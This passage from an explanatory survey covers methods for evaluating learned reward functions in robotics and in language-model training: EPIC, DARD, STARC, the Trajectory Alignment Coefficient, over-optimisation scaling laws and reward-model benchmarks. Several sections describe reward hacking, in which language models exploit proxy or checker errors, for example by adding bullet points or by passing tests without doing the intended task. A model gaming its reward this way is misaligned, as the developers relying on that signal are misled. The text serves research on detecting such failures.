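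Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It needs a model that predicts which states can follow a given state and action. The new canonical form is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state that the model predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is one that it predicts after $s'$. Shaping still cancels, and the distance again comes from the correlation. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are usually close together, so the learned reward's answers should be more reliable. In the two-state example, every move is possible, and DARD gives the same canonical values as EPIC.

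Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Reacher, the robot-arm task from earlier, with synthetic data. The table gives the results for random coverage.

| Reward | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return of trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, with random numbers for impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
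| Regression, with impossible transitions in the training data | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The preference reward has a smaller EPIC distance than the ordinary regression reward, although agents trained on the preference reward did much worse. Adding impossible transitions to the regression reward's training data cut its EPIC distance from 0.182 to 0.027 and hardly changed its agents' returns. This is good evidence that the regression reward's outputs for impossible transitions had inflated the distance.

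DARD ranks the regression and preference rewards correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014, while the returns of the agents trained on them differ by almost 50 points. The distances also depend heavily on coverage. With an expert's transitions, the regression reward's distance was 0.184, almost three times the preference reward's distance with random transitions, even though the preference reward is much worse. DARD distances can help to rank rewards measured under the same conditions, but they don't measure a reward's quality in absolute terms.

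The method also assumes that the environment will work much the same way when people use the reward. If a wall might be removed later, moves through it matter a great deal even though they are impossible today, so a distance that ignores them could be falsely reassuring. In PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues also found that small errors in the learned reward can swamp the comparison when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, because all the transitions available from a state then earn nearly the same reward.

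### A guarantee in both directions

A small EPIC distance limits regret, but there may be no regret even when the distance is large. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) sought distances with guarantees in both directions. Because training seldom finds the best policy in practice, they also considered any change of policy, not just a switch between two best policies.

Suppose training on a learned reward $\hat R$ takes an agent from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$, which earns at least as much under $\hat R$. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the engineered reward $R$. A distance $d$ is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that every change of this kind satisfies

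$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R).$$

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so a small distance limits the share of this gap that the agent can lose. A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one such change loses at least $L$ times the gap times the distance. A large value of a complete distance therefore always means that training on the learned reward could cause a substantial loss.

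STARC stands for standardised reward comparison, and it is a family of distances with a common recipe:

1. Put both rewards into a canonical form that removes potential shaping and any differences that can't affect behaviour in the given environment.
2. Divide each canonical reward by a measure of its size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The second kind of difference in step 1 arises when chance decides what follows an action. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome is worth the same on average as 2 for x and 0 for y, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. One canonical form that removes such differences is

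$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\big],$$

where $S'$ is the state that follows $s$ and $a$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. In the two-state example, this also gives −0.5 for arriving in x and 0.5 for arriving in y.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other sound and complete distance agrees with the STARC distances up to constant factors. They conclude that another distance is unlikely to be substantially better, though the constant factors can still matter in practice.

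### The case against EPIC and DARD

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC is not sound. To see how it can fail, suppose an agent chooses between two buttons at every step. Two reward functions both give plus or minus 1,000 points depending on the next state, which chance alone determines. One adds 1 point for the left button, and the other adds 1 point for the right button. The random points account for nearly all the variation in both reward functions, so the two correlate almost perfectly and the EPIC distance is close to 0. But the agent controls only which button it presses, and the best button is different under each reward function.

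This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' theorem, which allows for more regret when the rewards are large. The agent loses only the points for the button, which are tiny compared with the lottery payments but are all it could have gained. Skalse and colleagues argue for comparing the loss with what the agent could have gained, which seems right for judging a learned reward.

The two main criticisms of DARD are that Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret and that impossible transitions can still affect the distance. In one example, an environment moves through three states in a fixed loop whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give zero reward for every move in the loop and differ only on moves that never happen. The DARD distance between them is positive, even though the agent's actions make no difference.

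To see which distances work best in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated each distance's correlation with the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that uses the same measures of size and distance as EPIC and DARD. A STARC distance with different measures reached 0.873.

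Such choices can matter more than the canonical form. With a poor choice, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell from 0.778 to 0.052. The experiment also used random rewards, whereas learned rewards tend to be wrong mainly about unfamiliar behaviour. The environments were small enough to calculate everything exactly, so the figures don't include the sampling errors that arise in large ones.

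Those errors can be large. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances between the engineered reward and four others.

| Compared with the engineered reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward that adds a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The engineered reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the true distance to the shaped reward is 0. This version of STARC runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for exact opposites, with unrelated rewards at about 1.41. The estimate for the reversed reward is therefore too low, and noise seems to pull all the estimates towards 1.41. A researcher who got 0.90 for a learned reward couldn't tell whether it was flawed or equivalent to the engineered one. Estimating the distance to a randomly shaped copy of the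 engineered reward, as Skalse and colleagues did, at least shows how large a value noise alone can produce.

### When there is no reference reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare a learned reward with a reference reward. The hand-engineered reward can serve as the reference on a benchmark, but researchers rarely have a reward they can trust for this purpose outside benchmarks.

Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a substitute reference from a large set of human judgements. EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is 0.05 from the true reward and a new reward is 0.10 from the substitute, the new reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. But someone still has to establish how far the substitute is from the true reward. Another suggestion is to learn rewards by several methods and see which are close together, since rewards that agree are more likely to be right.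 Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods learned from the same clips, because the rewards may share errors.

Yu and colleagues describe inspecting a reward without a reference reward by reshaping it so that a plot of it is easier to read. Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy, so features of the plot may also hold for the original reward. A person then has to judge whether the plot looks right.

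The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced earlier, needs no reference reward either, because human rankings are the standard. Muslimani and colleagues calculate it from pairs of behaviours that both the person and the reward have ranked:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

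The driving reward from earlier gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so it ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked one. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The four behaviours make six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If a crash scored −90, the risky car would average 0 and tie with the parked one, and the coefficient would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91.

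The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. Here the single disagreement is over whether to accept a crash on every tenth trip. Despite the score of 0.67, an agent with no safer way to drive would crash regularly.

Like episode return correlation, the coefficient is unaffected by potential shaping only if both behaviours in each pair start under the same conditions. The coefficient also depends on which behaviours people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set and produced theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty grid world, scores based on 12 examples correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, but a robot or a car can behave in far more ways.

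### Testing the coefficient with practitioners

In Muslimani and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty study, practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. But the ranking that supposedly came from an expert was based on the task measure, so the study doesn't show what happens when a real expert misranks some examples.

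*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test from 2026, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. They watched 15 of the 148 pairs of videos that one of the researchers, acting as the expert, had compared. Each time they changed a weight, they saw the new returns for both videos in every pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

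The researchers then trained five agents on each practitioner's final reward. Agents trained on rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% comes almost entirely from one practitioner's reward, and a second reward that worked as well would have doubled that group's average.

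The coefficient also reduced practitioners' reported mental effort by 30%, but it didn't save many steps. Those who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

A reward that agrees with a person's rankings isn't guaranteed to produce a good agent, as the earlier results with learned rewards in Lunar Lander showed. The coefficient can show that a reward ranks known behaviour wrongly, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn from the reward or what new behaviour the agent might discover during training.

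### Trying the reward somewhere else

Researchers can also test a reward by training agents on it in environments other than the one where the reward was learned. This takes longer than calculating a distance and brings back the problem of agents that fail to learn, but it can reveal errors like the one in the example with A, B and C.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) learned rewards for delivery routes and tested them on new maps. In their grid worlds, a robot crosses brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the reward gives each terrain a weight. They learned the weights on one map and tested them on three others. In a second task, they learned weights for distance, travel time and slope on an artificial network of nine junctions and tested them on a real street map.

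A single map may never force a choice that reveals what the user wants. If the shortest route avoids grass anyway, the user's answers won't show how much they mind grass. The researchers' method, CRED, therefore also asks about imagined maps:

1. It samples several sets of weights that fit the user's answers so far and keeps the ones that differ most.
2. It trains an agent on each set and records the agents' routes.
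3. It finds the pair of routes whose comparison would reveal most about the weights.
4. It repeats this on altered maps and asks the user about the most informative pair it has found.

Ten simulated users with different weights answered the questions. The table shows what percentage less reward agents earned on the test maps than they would have with the true weights.

| How the method chose its questions | Grid worlds | Street map |
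|---|---|---|
| Routes from random movement, one map | 4.4% | 0.33% |
| Routes based on the average estimate of the weights, one map | 6.3% | 0.62% |
| Routes based on the average estimate, imagined maps | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Routes based on varied estimates, one map | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Routes based on varied estimates, imagined maps (CRED) | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Neither imagined maps nor varied estimates helped much alone. On the street map, each did worse than asking about random routes, and in the grid worlds only the combination did clearly better. Tung and colleagues don't report a statistically significant advantage on the street map, where asking about random routes already came within a third of a percent of the best result.

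These rewards could also go wrong in fewer ways than a neural network that works from images. Tung and colleagues specified the features that mattered and assumed that the same weights were right on every map, so only the weights could be wrong. A network can also learn to rely on the wrong features, such as the colour of the ground instead of the terrain. It could then rank every route correctly on the training map but fail on a map where grass is brown.

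## Language models, where the original reward is missing

Simulated robots and Atari games come with a programmed reward, but nobody knows how to write a program that calculates how much a language model's reply would help someone whose landlord won't fix a leak. The learned reward is the only reward available, so there is no engineered return to compare it with.

When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the agent. It receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets one reward for the whole response. The learned reward comes from a second language model, called a reward model, that outputs a number instead of text. Researchers usually fit the reward model to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as in the robotics experiments.

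People can judge the trained model directly, but it takes many judgements to tell apart two models of similar quality. Tracking quality during training means collecting that many judgements at every checkpoint.

### A reward model that stands in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a gold reward model. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the true reward. The experiment then went as follows:

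1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and a program marked the higher-scoring one as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learned from the comparisons. Proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. The researchers optimised the language model's responses for a high proxy score and used the gold model to measure the result.

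This is the synthetic-label experiment from robotics, with the gold model in place of the engineered reward. In step 4, Gao and colleagues used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the language model's weights don't change.

### Over-optimisation

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is over-optimisation. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the responses had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

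$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for the two methods. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2 and returns to 0 when $d$ is 4. The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the gain peaks when choosing from about 150 responses and disappears when choosing from about 24 million. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

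Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising movement away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

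Part of the gap between the two scores comes from noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus an unrelated error of equal variance, a response 2 points above average on the proxy will on average be only 1 point above average on the gold model. Under the researchers' assumptions, this noise makes the gains smaller but can't turn them into losses. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Frozen rewards failed in Atari games for a similar reason.

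One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons and train a new proxy several times during training. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances are additive, the formula predicts that $k$ rounds raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two then raises the score as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

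Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but they didn't find a simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the gold rewards of possible responses as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain in gold reward can't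 exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $\sigma$ = 1, $p$ = 0.01 and no limit on $K$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26, and a million allow at most 4.45. The formula also suggests stopping once $K$ passes the logarithm, because the labels then contain no further information to use and more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

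They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The data hardly distinguish the two curves. The experiments used best-of-n selection and reweighting of existing responses. The dependence has not been tested with human labels or by actually training the language model.

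### The gold model is a learned reward too

A gold reward model also makes mistakes. If it overrates long answers, a language model that learns to ramble will score highly, and the proxy will probably pick up the same fault from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They measured the mismatch between the proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. Their gold model and proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, so the gold model may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than a person would be.

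The design is still useful because, as with synthetic labels in robotics, the gold model defines the goal. Researchers can measure how many labels a proxy needs to reproduce that goal and how far a policy can be optimised against the proxy before the gold score falls. A falling gold score shows that the proxy has diverged from the gold model, even if the gold model was a poor guide to human preferences. A rising gold score is much weaker evidence that people would like the answers better. Repeating the experiment with a different gold model makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's quirks, but the two models may share faults.

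### Accuracy and reward variance

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy leaves out something that affects learning speed, namely how far apart the rewards are. For a prompt $x$ and a language model $\pi$, they define the reward variance as

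$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the responses that the language model writes to $x$. Responses that it never writes don't count.

Suppose a language model gives one of three responses to a prompt, each a third of the time, and two reward models score them.

| Response | Gold reward | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
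|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −0.01 | 0 |

P ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 1, but its variance is only 0.00007. Q ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 0.67, and its variance is also 0.67.

The standard training methods for language models are policy gradient methods, which make responses with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest case, every response has its own adjustable number that sets its probability, and training changes that number at the rate

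$$\pi(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big).$$

For response A, this is 0.0033 under P and 0.33 under Q. Q therefore moves the language model towards the best answer 100 times as fast as P, despite its mistake about the other two responses.

Multiplying P's rewards by 100 would solve the problem here, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale to rule out such differences in scale. But a reward model can still have low variance if most of its range covers responses that the language model hardly ever writes. It might give 1 to a lawyer's letter, −1 to gibberish, and between 0.49 and 0.51 to all ordinary replies. Even if it ranked every response correctly, a language model that writes only ordinary replies would learn very slowly from it.

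### A lower bound on training time

This kind of training adjusts the language model's parameters to increase the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. When reward variance is low, small changes to the starting parameters barely change this objective.

Razin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For some constant $c$, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount is at least

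$$c \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and nothing else changes, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound holds for an increase in any reward, including the gold reward.

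The proof shows that when the variance is low, the slope starts shallow and changes slowly. Both are needed, because a slope that starts shallow could otherwise become steep after a few steps. The result only sets a minimum time for learning, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

They also prove that for any initial model, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the gold reward than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate reward model is faster because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable number, as in the example above, and that training uses exact averages over all possible responses. Neither assumption holds for real language models, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments.

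### The Pythia experiment

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and used a published reward model called ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. One learned only from comparisons of Pythia's own responses. For the other four, some or all of the comparisons were of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The researchers made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

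| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers trained Pythia on each reward for six epochs, or passes through the prompts, with three runs per reward. Training on the squeezed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The gain correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

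Six reward models are very few for estimating a correlation, and the negative correlation with accuracy depends heavily on the squeezed model. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rise together, so those five can't show which of the two matters. Razin and colleagues note that the correlation with accuracy can change with the choice of reward models. The squeezed model is better evidence, because it ranks every pair correctly and training on it was still slow.

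In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold model. All five reward models in the table that learned from comparisons had higher variance than the gold model. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards, and it could fall as the language model exploited their errors. Shaped rewards in control tasks likewise sped up learning without necessarily improving the final result.

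### Which language model, and which use

Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward only to answer A and another only to answer B, and both answers are good. A language model that often writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The second reward model is better for a language model that often writes B and almost never writes A.

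Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models with language models from the Pythia and Llama families, and found that the reward model that led to the largest gain in gold score varied by language model. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so these gains didn't carry over to the gold score.

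Accuracy is enough for best-of-n selection, which only requires finding the highest-scoring response. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response available, however close together its scores are, so the squeezed gold model would select the same responses as the original.

### Errors that speed up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in a reward model can help. Suppose a language model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one 69% of the time, and that these earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. At the rate given in the earlier example, the mediocre answer's number grows at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The model soon writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer, so the reward variance falls close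 to zero and progress stalls.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its measured accuracy falls, but only the excellent answer then earns more than the average, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that in a simple setting like this one, the time saved can be arbitrarily large.

A comparison of judges shows how far accuracy and usefulness can diverge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter language model on science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. A small judge model estimated whether the answer met each item, and GPT-4o supplied both the labels for training the judges and the final scores. The table shows how well judges of each size agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed set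 of answers (1 is perfect) and how the language model scored after training.

| Judge's parameters | Agreement with GPT-4o | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The language model scored 0.232 before training. The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed best with GPT-4o but led to the worst result. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges bunched their rewards near the end of the scale, leaving the training algorithm little variation to learn from. Their explanation fits the theory, but they didn't test it separately. The comparison also covers only one family of language models and one set of questions.

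They checked the gold scores against people's preferences. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred the model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to the untrained one in 72 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 80. This supports the claim that training helped, but not the ranking of the four judges.

### Do benchmarks predict the result of training?

A benchmark for reward models usually measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, which takes much less compute than training a language model. RewardBench, the first widely used one, was already becoming less useful as a guide in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, training a language model with those that scored higher on RewardBench gave worse results.

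*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses.

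The results differed when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the published reward model directly.

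Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train four language models. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses with below-average rewards, since training makes those responses less likely. This version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation was also below 0.4. The pattern was similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

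Two reward models with nearly the same benchmark score can have opposite effects on the language model they are used to train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each then supplied the reward for training the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model improved with the first reward model and collapsed with the second, which had the slightly higher RewardBench 2 score.

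Lai and colleagues examined whether the judges' reasons were sound. A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic one uses bullet points. A language model trained with this judge can earn rewards by adding bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 37% of the second judge's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20% of the first judge's. Across all their judges, results after training correlated at 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned, and at 0.38 with accuracy alone.

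That result is promising, but it comes from only a handful of judges. Lai and colleagues had trained some of them specifically to give sound reasons, and another language model assessed which reasons were sound. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with results from best-of-n selection and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do.

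### Programmed checkers

Engineered rewards are still possible for mathematics and code. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

Checkers have the same weaknesses as other engineered rewards. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checkers usually ignore the steps of a solution and sometimes misread the answer, and that tests for code are always incomplete. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that a checker can also reject correct answers, which deprives the language model of useful feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes over-optimisation against checkers as well as reward models. The responses pass the check without doing what the developers wanted.

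Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. In some of its experiments, a language model uses rubrics to grade answers to medical questions, and the researchers measured the grader's errors in the same quick set-up that they used for training. The collapse that Lai and colleagues saw suggests otherwise. The two findings are compatible if the kind of error matters more than the number. Random errors tend to average out over many responses, but a language model can learn to exploit a consistent preference for bullet points.

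The design of a checker also affects learning speed. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easy one with half points, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. Responses that follow only the easy instruction are like the mediocre answers in the earlier example. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. However, under the all-or-nothing reward, a model that never follows both instructions gets no reward to learn from.

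### Comparing a checker with a learned reward

On a task with a checker, researchers can repeat the original test by training one copy of a language model on the checker and another on a learned reward. If the same checker also supplies the final score, the copy trained on it has an advantage, and any tricks it has learned for passing the check will count in its favour. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* uses one reward per training run, then applies several scorers to the same answers in mathematics and code to avoid relying on one.

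The effect of training also depends on how many tries the model gets. Earlier work reviewed in the same paper found that training can make a language model more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the untrained model solves more problems given many tries. Other researchers found that longer training can also improve results with many tries.

Lai and colleagues ran one half of such a comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on ordinary users' prompts with six different learned judges, then tested it on eight benchmarks. Five have known answers or programmed checks, and language models grade the other three.

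| Benchmark | Scoring | Before training | After training, range over six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Known answers | 77.6 | 73.7 to 77.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Known answers | 67.6 | 58.3 to 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | Known answers | 60.9 | 57.1 to 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Tests | 50.8 | 47.4 to 51.5 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | Programmed checks | 32.0 | 26.9 to 35.0 |
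| WildBench (general requests) | Language model | 72.8 | 79.4 to 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | Language model | 26.5 | 46.6 to 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (conversation) | Language model | 42.9 | 51.7 to 58.6 |

All 18 scores from language-model graders went up, and 27 of the 30 scores from answer keys and programs went down, mostly by a few points. The learned judges and the graders may give high scores to the same features, whether or not those features make an answer better. Alternatively, because the training prompts were general requests, the language model may have got better at those and slightly worse at mathematics and code. Training two more copies on mathematics problems, one with a checker and one with a learned judge, would help separate the two explanations.
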